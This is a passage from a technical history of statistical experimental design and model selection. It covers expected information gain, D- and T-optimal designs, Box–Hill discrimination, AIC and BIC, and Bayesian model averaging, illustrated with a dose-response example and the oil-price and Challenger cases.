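Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used entropy to score an experiment before anyone performs it. The score is now usually called the expected information gain:

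expected information gain = entropy before − average entropy after

The average is over all the results the experiment might give, each weighted by its predictive probability. A single result can increase the entropy, for instance by contradicting a family that looked nearly certain, but the average gain is never negative. Lindley proposed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a particular decision.

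In the linear family, a reading at dose x reduces the variance of s from 4 to 1/(1/4 + x²), whatever the reading turns out to be. The expected information gain about s is therefore

½ ln(4 × (1/4 + x²)) = ½ ln(1 + 4x²)

The last bracket is the predictive variance of the reading, and the noise has variance 1, so the gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of predictive variance to noise variance. The experimenter therefore learns most about s by taking a reading where the result is most uncertain for reasons other than noise.

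The formula for the quadratic family has x⁴ in place of x². At full dose, the gain is 0.805 nats in both families. At half dose, the gain is 0.347 nats in the linear family and 0.112 nats in the quadratic family.

### D-optimal designs

The most common criterion for estimation experiments came from a different direction. It doesn't need a prior, and it goes back to Ronald Fisher's idea of the information that data carry about a parameter. Suppose a family predicts a mean f(x, θ) for a measurement at setting x, and the noise has variance 1. The information matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, and its entry for parameters j and k is

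M_jk = Σ (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k)

where the sum runs over all the measurements. A measurement adds a lot to the matrix if its predicted mean is sensitive to the parameters. The inverse of the matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region, the set of parameter values compatible with the data. Cochran credits a 1959 paper by George Box and Henry Lucas with starting intensive work on the criterion for non-linear models. The criterion is attractive partly because rescaling the parameters doesn't change the best design. According to Pinto, Lobão and Monteiro (1990), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Parameter Estimation*, D-optimal designs can concentrate on the parameter that affects the predictions most and leave the others poorly known.

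Lindley's measure leads to nearly the same criterion. Ng and Chick, in *Design of Follow-Up Experiments for Improving Model Discrimination and Parameter Estimation*, show that in a linear model with normal noise, the expected information gain about the parameters is a constant plus half the log determinant of the sum of the information matrix and the prior precision matrix.

The dose example has one parameter, so the matrix is a single number, the sum of x² in the linear family and the sum of x⁴ in the quadratic family. Both sums are largest when every reading is at x = 1. One full-dose reading gives as much precision as four half-dose readings in the linear family and sixteen in the quadratic. An experimenter who wants to know s should therefore use only full doses, whichever family is right. But full-dose readings would leave the odds between the families unchanged, however many were taken.

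In many models, the best design depends on the parameters the experiment is meant to estimate. Fisher's first published design problem, from 1922, was to estimate the density of small organisms in a liquid by testing whether samples are sterile. The best sample volume contains 1.59 organisms on average, so choosing it requires knowing the density. Cochran points out that an experimenter who already knew the density would not need the statistician's advice. One practical solution is to start from a guess and revise the design as results come in.

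D-optimal designs also tend to use very few different settings. For a quantity that decays as θ₁e^(−θ₂t), the best two measurements are at the earliest possible time and 1/θ₂ later. In several chemical examples from 1968, the best use of extra measurements was to repeat the original few. With measurements at only two times, however, many other two-parameter curves fit the averages as well as exponential decay does. Box and Lucas noted that such a design provides no test of the model.

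### How much a compromise costs

Pukelsheim and Rosenberger (1993), in *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, give a well-known kind of example in which an experimenter can measure at any x from −1 to 1 and expects a quadratic curve, but wants to know if a cubic term is also present. The D-optimal design for the quadratic puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1. At all three points x³ equals x, so the experimenter cannot distinguish a cubic term from a change in the coefficient of x.

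The table compares this design with three others. An efficiency of 75% means that 100 measurements are roughly as useful as 75 under the best design for that purpose.

| Design | Efficiency for detecting a cubic term | Efficiency for estimating the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| A third each at −1, 0 and 1 | 0% | 100% |
| A sixth each at ±1, a third each at ±½ | 100% | 75% |
| A fifth each at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 | 72% | 84% |
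| Best for the quadratic, given at least 50% for the cubic term | 50% | 94% |

A design chosen only for estimation makes discrimination impossible, but one chosen only for discrimination loses just a quarter of the efficiency for estimation. Giving up 6% of the efficiency for the quadratic is enough to make the cubic term detectable with reasonable effort.

### The largest gap between predictions

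The simplest rule for choosing a discrimination experiment is to measure where the rivals disagree most. William Hunter and Albey Reiner turned this into a procedure in 1965. *Robust Discrimination Designs* states it as a formula: fit both families to the data so far, then take the next measurement at the x that maximises

[f₁(x, θ̂₁) − f₂(x, θ̂₂)]²

where θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the current estimates. If s is estimated as 10 in both dose families, the gap is 10x − 10x². It is largest at half dose, where the predictions are 5 and 2.5.

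Hunter and Reiner's rule treats the fitted predictions as exact, so it gives a gap of 2.5 the same score whether the predictions are precise or uncertain. The gap is useful when they are precise, but it may mean very little when they are uncertain, because either family could then produce almost any result in the region.

### The expected drop in entropy over families

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, addressed this problem for investigators who want to find the mechanism behind a phenomenon, which may mean choosing among several equations. Their procedure assigns each family a probability, updates the probabilities after every experiment, and selects the next experiment to give the largest expected drop in their entropy. This expected drop is Lindley's expected information gain with the identity of the family as the unknown.

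The exact value requires a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it. For two families with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whose predictive distributions are normal with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the bound is

D = ½ p₁p₂ [ (v₁ − v₂)²/(v₁v₂) + (m₁ − m₂)² (1/v₁ + 1/v₂) ]

The second term in the square brackets usually dominates. It is Hunter and Reiner's squared gap, in effect divided by the variance of the predictions, which includes the noise and the uncertainty about the parameters. For non-linear models, Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, describe the usual approximation, which combines the covariances of the parameter estimates with the sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter.

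Before any readings, D in the dose example is largest at x ≈ 0.42 rather than at half dose, x = 0.5. The gap between the predictions is slightly smaller there, 2.44 instead of 2.5, but their variances are also smaller, 1.71 and 1.12 instead of 2 and 1.25. A full-dose reading of 10 reduces the uncertainty in s, so the parameters contribute less to the variance and the best dose rises to about 0.47.

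Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the gain when a lower bound would guarantee a minimum gain. The dose example shows how loose the upper bound, D, can be. At half dose, D is 1.04 nats, but the expected gain cannot exceed the entropy over the two families, which is 0.693 nats, and its exact value is 0.332. D is useless here as a forecast of the gain, but it can still rank the doses sensibly.

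Cochran reports one of Box and Hill's simulated tests, which compared models of first-, second-, third- and fourth-order reactions. A reaction's order describes how its speed depends on concentration. After four initial runs, the third-order model had a probability of 0.50 and the second-order model, the true one, had 0.43. Four more runs, selected using the criterion, raised the second-order model's probability to 1.00 to two decimal places.

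The procedure had more trouble when the simplest family was true and all its rivals contained it as a special case. In later simulations by Steven Sidik, which Cochran also reports, the probability of the simplest family rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 and fluctuated erratically there. This case is hard for any discrimination criterion because the larger families can reproduce the true curve exactly at every setting, so only the Occam factor counts against them.

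### T-optimality: the gap left after the rival adapts

Half dose is a good place to separate the dose families if s is close to 10 in both, because their predictions there differ by about 2.5. But that gap can disappear when s is unknown. If the linear family is true with s = 10, and the experimenter takes every reading at half dose with no other information about s, the quadratic family can fit the readings just as well with s = 20.

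Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov took account of this in 1975. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) calls theirs a fundamental paper and notes that its worked example compared a constant with a quadratic curve. Fedorov and Khaborov (1984), in *Duality of Optimal Designs for Model Discriminating and Parameter Estimation Problems*, give the criterion in general form. Take one family as true, with known parameters, and let f₁(x) be its prediction. A design puts a share w_i of the measurements at each setting x_i. The T-optimal design maximises

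T = min over θ₂ of Σ w_i [f₁(x_i) − f₂(x_i, θ₂)]²

For each design, the experimenter finds the parameters θ₂ that bring the rival family as close as possible to the truth, then chooses the design for which this best fit is worst.

With the linear family true and s = 10, the rival predicts t·x² for some t of its choosing, and the gap is 10x − t·x². If t is greater than 10, the gap has a peak of 25/t at x = 5/t and is negative at full dose, where it equals 10 − t. In the best design these two gaps have the same size:

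25/t = t − 10, so t = 5 + √50 ≈ 12.07

The two doses are then x = 5/t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 and x = 1, with a gap of 2.07 at each.

The shares of readings at the two doses must make t = 12.07 the rival's best fit. A small increase in t improves the fit at the low dose and worsens it at full dose. These effects balance when w·x² = 1 − w, where x is the low dose and w is its share of the readings. The T-optimal design puts about 85% of the readings at a dose of 0.41 and 15% at full dose. The full-dose readings alone can't distinguish the families, but they stop the quadratic family from matching the low-dose readings with a larger t.

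The average squared gap under this design is 4.29. It is zero if the readings are all at full dose or all at half dose. An even split between the two gives 2.94, which is 69% of the maximum. The even split keeps 63% of the available information about s in the linear family, compared with 29% for the T-optimal design.

T-optimality is also circular, because the experimenter has to assume which family is true to find the design that will reveal it. If the quadratic family is true, the best doses are still 0.41 and 1, but the shares change to 71% and 29%. The criterion fails if the rival contains the true family as a special case, because the rival can then always fit perfectly and T is zero for every design. For nested families, the experimenter therefore has to assume that the larger one is true.

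If the experimenter refits both families after every reading, Hunter and Reiner's rule approaches the T-optimal mixture in the long run, without anyone having to calculate it. Suppose a linear truth gives noise-free readings of 10 at full dose and 5 at half dose. The quadratic family's best fit is then s = 10.6, and the gap between the two fits is largest at a dose of 0.47. Further readings at low doses raise s until, at about 12.07, the gap becomes largest at full dose and the rule selects that dose again.

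### One criterion for both unknowns

These criteria give an experimenter who cares about both the family and its parameters two scores but no rule for combining them. In 1975 Borth proposed using the joint entropy of the family S and its parameters θ.

The entropy of a pair separates into two parts:

H(S, θ) = H(S) + Σ p(S) · H(θ | S)

The first part is the entropy of the list of families. The second is the entropy of the parameters within each family, averaged over the families. The same equation holds after a result y, with p(S | y) in place of p(S) and every other distribution updated in the same way. Subtracting the average entropy afterwards from the entropy before gives the chain rule for information:

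expected gain about (S, θ) = expected gain about S + Σ p(S) · (expected gain about θ within S)

The weights in the last term are the probabilities before the experiment, because averaging over possible results turns p(S | y)·p(y) into p(S)·p(y | S). The equation corresponds to splitting Draper's posterior into p(S | data) and p(θ | data, S). The structural and parametric gains add up exactly, with no overlap.

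The table gives both terms for the dose example, in nats. The lower half shows the position after a full-dose reading of 10.

| Next reading | Gain about the family | Average gain about s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before any readings* | | | |
| Full dose | 0 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Half dose | 0.332 | 0.229 | 0.561 |
| *After a reading of 10 at full dose* | | | |
| Full dose | 0 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
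| Half dose | 0.414 | 0.058 | 0.472 |

The joint criterion first selects a measurement of s, because most of the removable uncertainty is about s. A second full-dose reading would remove much less uncertainty than the first, so the criterion next selects an experiment to tell the families apart.

The full-dose reading also raised the value of the half-dose reading for discrimination, from 0.332 to 0.414, although it did not itself discriminate between the families. Before the full-dose reading, both families could easily account for a half-dose result of 3.5 with a plausible value of s, 7 in the linear family and 14 in the quadratic. Afterwards, s is probably between 8.2 and 11.8 in either family, so neither can produce 3.5 without noise. The families' predictions have become narrower and overlap less. In *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*,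 Sidik (1972) makes the general point that precise predictions can discriminate between families even if their means are not far apart, using a version of Box and Hill's procedure that includes priors on the parameters.

Adding the two terms gives a nat about s the same weight as a nat about the family, but an experimenter may value them differently. Someone who can take only one reading and cares only about the mechanism should ignore the joint criterion, which would take that reading at full dose and leave the odds between the families even. The terms also have different ranges. The gain about two families cannot exceed 0.693 nats, while the gain about parameters has no upper limit and tends to grow with their number. Ng and Chick object to Borth's criterion partly for this reason and partly because it needs computationally demanding numerical integration. They rescale each term by its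 range over the available designs and let the experimenter choose the weights.

### Is discrimination just estimation of another parameter?

Both dose families are cases of y = s·x^p + noise, so one could argue that discriminating between them is just a matter of estimating p, which a good estimation experiment for the larger model will do.

Fedorov and Khaborov support this view mathematically by proving that, for linear models, several criteria for testing a model are equivalent to criteria for estimating parameters. For example, the best design for testing whether a combination of parameters is zero is also the best design for estimating that combination. Under one set of assumptions, a discrimination criterion becomes D-optimality.

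But the conflict survives in the larger model as a conflict between parameters. The sensitivity of the predicted mean to p is s·x^p·ln x, which is zero at full dose, the best place to measure s when p is known. If the truth is near p = 1, the best designs are as follows:

| Aim | Best design |
|---|---|
| Estimate s, with p known | All readings at full dose |
| Estimate s and p together (D-optimal) | Half at full dose, half at 0.37 |
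| Estimate p, with s unknown | 22% at full dose, 78% at 0.28 |

Like the T-optimal design, the last design has most of its readings at a low dose and a minority at full dose to constrain s. The two designs use different doses because estimating p near 1 requires separating p = 1 from values like 1.1, while the T-optimal design separates p = 1 from p = 2.

An estimation experiment can therefore discriminate between the families if it includes the parameter that distinguishes them. An experimenter who adopts one of the two original families has left that parameter out. D-optimal design will then find the best way to measure s, but nothing in the design will show that the readings cannot test the equation. Where no sensible intermediate model exists, as with two distinct mechanisms, there may be no p to estimate.

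### Shifting from discrimination to estimation

Before Borth's proposal, Hill, Hunter and Wichern had combined the two aims in a more improvised way. Cochran gives their 1968 criterion for m families:

C = w · D/D_max + (1 − w) · Σ p_j · E_j/E_j,max

D is Box and Hill's score, and E_j is the determinant of the information matrix for family j. Each is divided by the largest value it could take, so that both are fractions of the best achievable. For the weight on discrimination they suggested

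w = [m(1 − p_best)/(m − 1)]^λ

where p_best is the probability of the leading family and λ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. When all the families are equally probable, w is 1 and only discrimination counts. As one family approaches certainty, w falls to zero and the criterion becomes an estimation criterion for that family.

In the dose example, this order is the opposite of Borth's. At the start, the criterion gives no weight to measuring s and selects a dose of about 0.42. Once readings have raised the linear family's probability to 0.88, w drops to about a quarter (with λ = 1), and most of the weight moves to measuring s. This order is sensible in that precise parameter values may be of little use if the equation is wrong. But the scheme can give too little weight to early measurements of s that would make it easier to tell the families apart.

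Hill, one of the inventors of the combined method, was later dissatisfied with it. Pinto and colleagues report that Hill's 1978 review found it gave worse parameter estimates and worse discrimination. This is plausible if the comparison is with methods that pursue each aim separately, since a weighted sum will often choose a setting that is best for neither. It would be a serious objection only if the combined method also did worse than splitting the same number of experiments between the two specialised methods.

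In 1983, Guido Buzzi-Ferraris and Pio Forzatti raised a separate complaint about the Box–Hill part, that its result can depend on the order in which the experiments were done (Alberton, Schwaab and colleagues, *Experimental design for the joint model discrimination and precise parameter estimation*, 2011). Exact Bayesian updating doesn't have this defect, because the marginal likelihood of a set of readings is the same in any order. The order can matter when the calculation relies on approximate predictions, based on whatever parameter estimates were available at the time. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed criteria that don't use the probabilities of the families. Researchers have since compared many of these rules in simulations and laboratories.

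### Early comparisons, and the cost of looking one step ahead

Meeter and colleagues ran some of the first computer comparisons, testing Box and Hill's rule against one that Herman Chernoff published in 1959. Chernoff's rule treats the currently most likely hypothesis as true and chooses the experiments that best distinguish it from the alternative that is hardest to rule out. As the cost per observation approaches zero, no other rule can do substantially better across all the hypotheses. Chernoff recognised that his rule might perform badly at the start, when the leading hypothesis is often wrong.

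In one problem, an experimenter has several coins, one of which lands heads with a different probability from the rest. Both probabilities are known, and the experimenter must find the odd coin by choosing which one to toss next. Tossing stops when the leading hypothesis is 99 times as likely as the next. In 100 simulated runs of a version with three coins, Chernoff's rule took 201 tosses on average, Box and Hill's took 140, and a modified version of Chernoff's took 115. The modified rule tosses the coin second most likely to be odd, whereas Box and Hill's always tosses the most likely. In this version, tossing the second most likely coin gives more information per toss in the long run.

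The differences were smaller in a problem with three normal populations, where the experimenter knew the three means but not which population had which mean. In one setting, Box and Hill's rule needed 191 observations on average, and two versions of Chernoff's needed 229 and 190.

Using a good rule to choose experiments mattered more than which good rule was used. Meeter and colleagues took another set of coins, for which Chernoff's and Box and Hill's rules always agree, and compared the rules with picking coins at random. The rules needed 1,518 tosses instead of 2,695 with three coins, and 6,060 instead of 24,206 with twelve. However, these problems had no unknown parameters, so the results don't show when to switch from measuring parameters to telling families apart.

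The rules of Hunter and Reiner, Box and Hill, and Borth, when applied one reading at a time, all choose the reading that would be best if it were the last. Planning further ahead means considering every result the next reading might give, the best response to each, every result of that response, and so on, so the number of cases multiplies at each step. With the coins, the modified rule, which came from reasoning about the long run, needed 18% fewer tosses than the one-step rule. This gives a rough idea of how many extra readings may be needed when planning only one reading ahead.

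A one-step rule also gives no credit to a reading whose main use is to prepare for a later one. Suppose that only full and half doses are available, and compare two plans for a pair of readings in the dose example:

| Plan | Expected gain about the family | Average gain about s |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-dose readings | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| One full-dose and one half-dose reading | 0.41 | 0.86 |

At the start, a one-step rule that scores readings only by how well they distinguish the families gives a full-dose reading a score of zero. When paired with a half-dose reading, however, a full-dose reading helps distinguish the families almost as much as a second half-dose reading would, and the mixed pair provides more than twice as much information about s. The two aims therefore barely conflict here when the experimenter plans both readings together. This result depends on the prior, which already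 contains a good deal of information about s. With much less prior knowledge of s and the same two doses, repeated half-dose readings would hardly separate the families, because each family could fit them by adjusting s, so a full-dose reading would be essential.

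## 1973 to 1999: choosing one family or averaging over several

Even well-chosen experiments often leave more than one family plausible. After the readings of 10 and 4.6 in the dose example, the linear family has a probability of 0.88 and the quadratic family 0.12. An analyst who needs a prediction can use the linear family alone or combine the predictions of both. Rules for choosing a single family spread quickly after 1973, partly because they needed almost no extra computing. Averaging over families was an older idea, but in 1995 Draper still described it as only just becoming routinely feasible.

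### Akaike's criterion

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate parameters, picks the values that give the data the highest probability. It can't choose between nested families, because it always favours the largest. In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed judging each fitted family by how well it would predict new data from the same source.

De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary with the same title as Akaike's paper, explains the argument. Let L be the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and k the number of parameters. ln L overstates how well the family will predict, because the analyst chose the parameter values to suit these particular data. In a large sample, the fitted values score about k/2 higher than the true values on the data used for fitting, on average, and about k/2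 lower on new data. Correcting for both differences gives ln L − k as an estimate of the score on new data. Akaike's information criterion, AIC, is this estimate multiplied by −2, so smaller values are better:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

The derivation assumes a large sample and a family that is at least close to the truth. De Leeuw compares the reasoning to cross-validation, in which an analyst fits a model to some of the data and scores it on the rest. AIC is meant to estimate the same quantity without refitting. *The Akaike information criterion* (2019) describes AIC as the first selection criterion to gain widespread acceptance.

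AIC can select very large models. One of Akaike's examples was a time series in which each value depends on earlier values. Whittle had used a sequence of significance tests to choose 4 earlier values, but AIC selected 65. Akaike took this as a warning about the tests, but it could equally be a reason to doubt AIC.

### Schwarz's criterion

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, started from Bayes' rule instead, and looked for the family with the highest posterior probability. For n observations, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

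ln p(data | S) = ln L − ½ k ln n + remainder

where the remainder stays bounded as n grows. The middle term is the Occam factor in another form. The range of plausible values for a parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter multiplies the marginal likelihood by a factor proportional to 1/√n, and the logarithm of 1/√n is −½ ln n. Dropping the remainder and multiplying by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion:

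BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

The priors are missing from this formula because their effect is in the remainder, which doesn't shrink to zero. A Bayes factor calculated from BIC can therefore be wrong by a constant factor however large the sample. For the earlier example of 100 measurements with z = 1.96, BIC gives a Bayes factor of 1.47 for the null hypothesis. This almost matches the exact value of 1.5 for a prior with standard deviation 1, but it is a tenth of the value for a prior with standard deviation 10. So BIC behaves much like a Bayes factor calculated with the unit information prior.

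The linear and quadratic dose families have one parameter each, so AIC and BIC both reduce to a comparison of best fits. The ratio of 7.5 between the best fits gives the linear family a probability of 0.88, which matches the exact calculation to two decimal places.

### Why the two criteria disagree

An extra parameter improves AIC if it raises 2 ln L by more than 2, and BIC if the rise is more than ln n. BIC is therefore stricter with 8 or more observations. If the choice is between a mean fixed at zero and an unknown mean, the extra parameter raises 2 ln L by z², so AIC adds it whenever |z| exceeds 1.41. The table shows how often each criterion adds the parameter when the true mean is zero.

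| Measurements | Value of z that BIC requires | AIC adds the parameter | BIC adds the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 16% | 13% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 16% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 16% | 0.2% |

AIC's error rate never falls, which is why, as de Leeuw notes, it need not converge on the true number of parameters.

But AIC is meant to find the family that will predict best, which may not be the true one. Suppose the true mean is 0.063, which is two standard errors from zero in a sample of 1,000. Treating it as zero adds 0.004 to the average squared error of a prediction, while estimating it adds only 0.001. Estimating the mean therefore gives better predictions. AIC selects the family with the estimated mean 72% of the time, and BIC selects it 26% of the time.

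Schwarz pointed out that Akaike's criterion cannot be optimal in large samples under the assumptions behind BIC. Those assumptions include a positive prior probability for the smaller family and a fixed penalty for choosing the wrong family. They suit Haldane's primroses, where two genes either share a chromosome or don't. They are harder to defend in a regression with dozens of weak influences, where no coefficient is likely to be exactly zero.

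### What selection discards

Under any criterion, selecting one family discards the probabilities and predictions of the others. It also hides how easily another family could have been selected. Preacher and Merkle (2012), in *The Problem of Model Selection Uncertainty in Structural Equation Modeling*, simulated data on nine variables from one model, drawing 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, and used BIC to choose among three simpler models. With 500 observations per sample, BIC selected model A 72% of the time and model B 24%. A researcher with a single sample would not know that a repeat of the study had a good chance of reversing the result. The choice did not become steadily more stable with more data. BIC selected A about 95% of the time with 80 to 200 observations, but usually selected B with 1,500 or more.

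Benedikt Pötscher, in the discussion printed with Draper's paper, argued that analysts go wrong after selecting a model, when they calculate error bars without allowing for the selection. If they allowed for it, he argued, the error bars would be right. Draper accepted this in principle. But the calculation requires an exact description of how the analyst arrived at the model, and Draper replied that nobody had managed to formalise the whole process of plotting, transforming and discarding that real analysts use.

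### Averaging and the variance split

Draper's alternative is to keep all the plausible structures and weight each one's prediction by its posterior probability. For a quantity y,

p(y | data) = Σ p(S_i | data) · p(y | data, S_i)

The weights come from the marginal likelihoods or an approximation such as BIC. Choosing the structures is harder. Draper recommends "staking out the corners in model space", which means adding a structure if it is plausible given the data and its predictions differ substantially from those of the structures already included.

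Let π_i be the posterior probability of structure i, and let μ_i and σ_i² be the mean and variance that it predicts for y. The averaged mean is μ = Σ π_i μ_i, and the variance splits into two parts:

variance of y = Σ π_i σ_i² + Σ π_i (μ_i − μ)²

Draper calls these the within-structure variance and the between-structure variance. An analyst who selects one structure sets the between-structure part to zero.

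In the dose example after both readings, consider the mean effect at a dose of 0.75. The linear family predicts 7.40 with variance 0.375, and the quadratic family predicts 5.85 with variance 0.241. The averaged mean is 7.21, and the two parts of the variance are

- within: 0.877 × 0.375 + 0.123 × 0.241 = 0.36
- between: 0.877 × 0.19² + 0.123 × 1.36² = 0.26

About 42% of the variance is therefore structural. The standard deviation is 0.79, compared with 0.61 for an analyst who adopts the linear family. The structural share depends heavily on the dose:

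| Dose | Linear prediction | Quadratic prediction | Within | Between | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 79% |
| 0.75 | 7.40 | 5.85 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 1 | 9.87 | 10.40 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 4% |

These figures are for the mean effect. A single new measurement also has a noise variance of 1, which would reduce the structural share at 0.75 to 16%.

The most probable family is not always the best one to report alone. In the discussion, David Spiegelhalter showed this with Darwin's plant heights, using six bell-shaped error distributions that ranged from very heavy tails to the normal curve. The most probable distribution had a weight of 0.29, but another, with a weight of 0.18, led to conclusions much closer to the average over all six.

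### The price of oil

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University asked 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They used ten econometric models and twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about factors such as supply, demand and economic growth. Under the "reference" scenario, on which their report concentrated, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread among them implied a 90% range of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like this one.

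Draper recalculated the forecast with all twelve scenarios, giving the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and the others 0.04 or 0.08. The Forum had not estimated how far a model's prediction might miss even under the right scenario, so Draper had to assume a figure, a standard deviation of 25% of the predicted price. The new forecast had a mean of $46 and a 90% range of $20 to $92. Its variance of 895 split into three parts:

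| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Differences between models within a scenario | 363 | 40% |
| Prediction error within a model and scenario | 178 | 20% |

The range of $27 to $51 reflected only the differences between models under a single scenario. Draper argues that decision-makers could have calculated the wider forecast in 1980, and would have hedged much more if they had.

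The case is good evidence that the original range was too narrow, but weaker evidence that averaging would have corrected the forecast. A price of $13 was still just below the 1% point of the new distribution, about $14, and even the most optimistic scenario had an average forecast of $29. Most of the extra width was also in the wrong direction, toward higher prices. Two scenarios assumed a sudden drop in OPEC production, and their average forecasts were $82 and $121. They had a combined weight of only 8% but account for nearly four-fifths of the variance between scenarios.

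### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and engineers had worried the night before that cold would make the rings less reliable. The forecast temperature was 31°F. The shuttle had flown 23 times before, never below 53°F.

In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the data available that night. Each flight had six joints, which gave 138 records of whether a joint's primary O-ring had eroded. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve relating the probability of erosion to temperature. Draper repeated the analysis with six structures, including two other S-shaped curves, the complementary log-log and the probit, and gave all six equal prior probabilities.

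| Structure | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Variance | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.29 |
| Probit | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| Logistic, adding leak-test pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Logistic, adding temperature squared | 0.54 | 0.204 | 0.06 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

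The first five structures fit almost equally well, and their curves nearly coincide between 53°F and 81°F but diverge at 31°F. The averaged probability of erosion is 0.88, with a variance of 0.047 (0.034 within structures and 0.013 between them), compared with a variance of 0.023 for the logistic curve alone. The 90% interval widens from (0.5, 1) in the 1989 analysis to (0.33, 1). Draper calculates that the 1989 analysis was about as informative as observing three joints at 31°F, while the averaged analysis is about as informative as observing one.

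Much of this widening comes from the logistic curve with a squared term, which has a posterior probability of only 6% but contributes over 40% of the total variance. Without it, the variance would be about 0.028. Murray Aitkin left this structure out of an analysis in the printed discussion because it allows the risk to fall as the temperature drops, contrary to what engineers knew about rubber. Since an improbable structure can add this much variance, choosing which structures to average over matters as much as the calculation itself.

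Averaging didn't change the practical conclusion. The launch looked unacceptably risky under the 1989 analysis and at least as risky under Draper's. Peter Donnelly explained in the discussion that, for a given average probability of erosion, more uncertainty about that probability raises the expected chance that at least one joint fails.

### Averaging becomes a standard method

The number of families made averaging difficult in practice. A regression with 30 possible predictors has over a billion subsets to average over. David Madigan and Adrian Raftery, who both contributed to the discussion of Draper's paper, had worked on two solutions. "Occam's window" averages over a much smaller set of likely models. The other method is a random walk that visits each model roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Madigan reported that, for most of the data sets they had analysed, averaging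 predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen.

Averaging also has a mathematical argument in its favor. Suppose an analyst's score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happens. Spiegelhalter noted that replacing the averaged distribution with any single family's can only reduce the expected score. But this expectation is calculated using the averaged distribution itself, so the argument shows that averaging is consistent with the analyst's own probabilities, not that those probabilities are good. Madigan's comparisons on real data are more persuasive, although they came from the developers of the methods.

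In 1999 Madigan and Raftery, with Jennifer Hoeting and Chris Volinsky, published *Bayesian Model Averaging: A Tutorial*, which later users cite as a general reference for the method. In *Model Uncertainty* (2004), Clyde and George call the progress of the preceding decade remarkable and credit it to advances in computing.

Averaging can narrow an interval as well as widen it. Parkinson and Liddle (2010), in *Application of Bayesian model averaging to measurements of the primordial power spectrum*, cite the tutorial and apply the method to five models of the small irregularities in the early universe. Under one model that included primordial gravitational waves, the ratio of their strength to that of variations in density was below 0.18 with 95% probability. Averaging over all five models lowered this limit to 0.16, because three of them set the ratio to zero. Averaging over only the two models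 that allow waves raised it to 0.30. Parkinson and Liddle acknowledge that these limits depend strongly on the priors.

### One larger model instead

The main alternative to averaging is continuous model expansion, which Draper illustrates with measurements of the speed of light. Every 20 years or so, physicists have accepted a new value that lies outside the error bars of the old one. The usual analysis treats each laboratory's readings as the true value plus random error. A better analysis adds an unknown bias for each laboratory and estimates the typical size of these biases. The usual analysis is the special case in which that typical size is zero.

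In the blog post *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman argues in general for fitting a larger model instead of averaging over several. Averaging over regressions with and without a predictor gives some probability to a coefficient of exactly zero, which pulls its estimate towards zero (shrinkage). A prior concentrated near zero produces shrinkage directly, without assuming that the coefficient might be exactly zero. Gelman concedes that averaging or selection can do better if the analyst has to use uninformative priors, because the large model then has no shrinkage. For rival models that don't fit together, Gelman would still build a "supermodel" that connects them, but admits to not always doing so.

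For the dose example, the larger model is y = s·x^p + noise. With a uniform prior on p from 0.5 to 3, the two readings give a mean effect of about 7.0 at a dose of 0.75, with a variance of 0.64. Averaging over the two families gave a mean of 7.2 and a variance of 0.62. These predictions are almost the same, but they would diverge with more data if the true exponent were 1.5. The larger model's estimate of p would approach 1.5, while the average would eventually put nearly all its weight on one of two wrong families.

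Andrew Grieve defended discrete families in the discussion, using the example of a trial in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. If the effect of the first treatment might carry over into the second period, an analysis that treats its size as completely unknown loses the within-patient comparison that is the main reason for using this design. Grieve therefore wanted "no carry-over" to remain a separate possibility. Draper suspected that the difficulty came from how Grieve had set up the problem. A prior that favours small carry-over effects, the kind of informative prior that Gelman recommends, would be a compromise. However, averaging remains the natural choice for distinct mechanisms with no sensible model in between.

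### Objections to averaging

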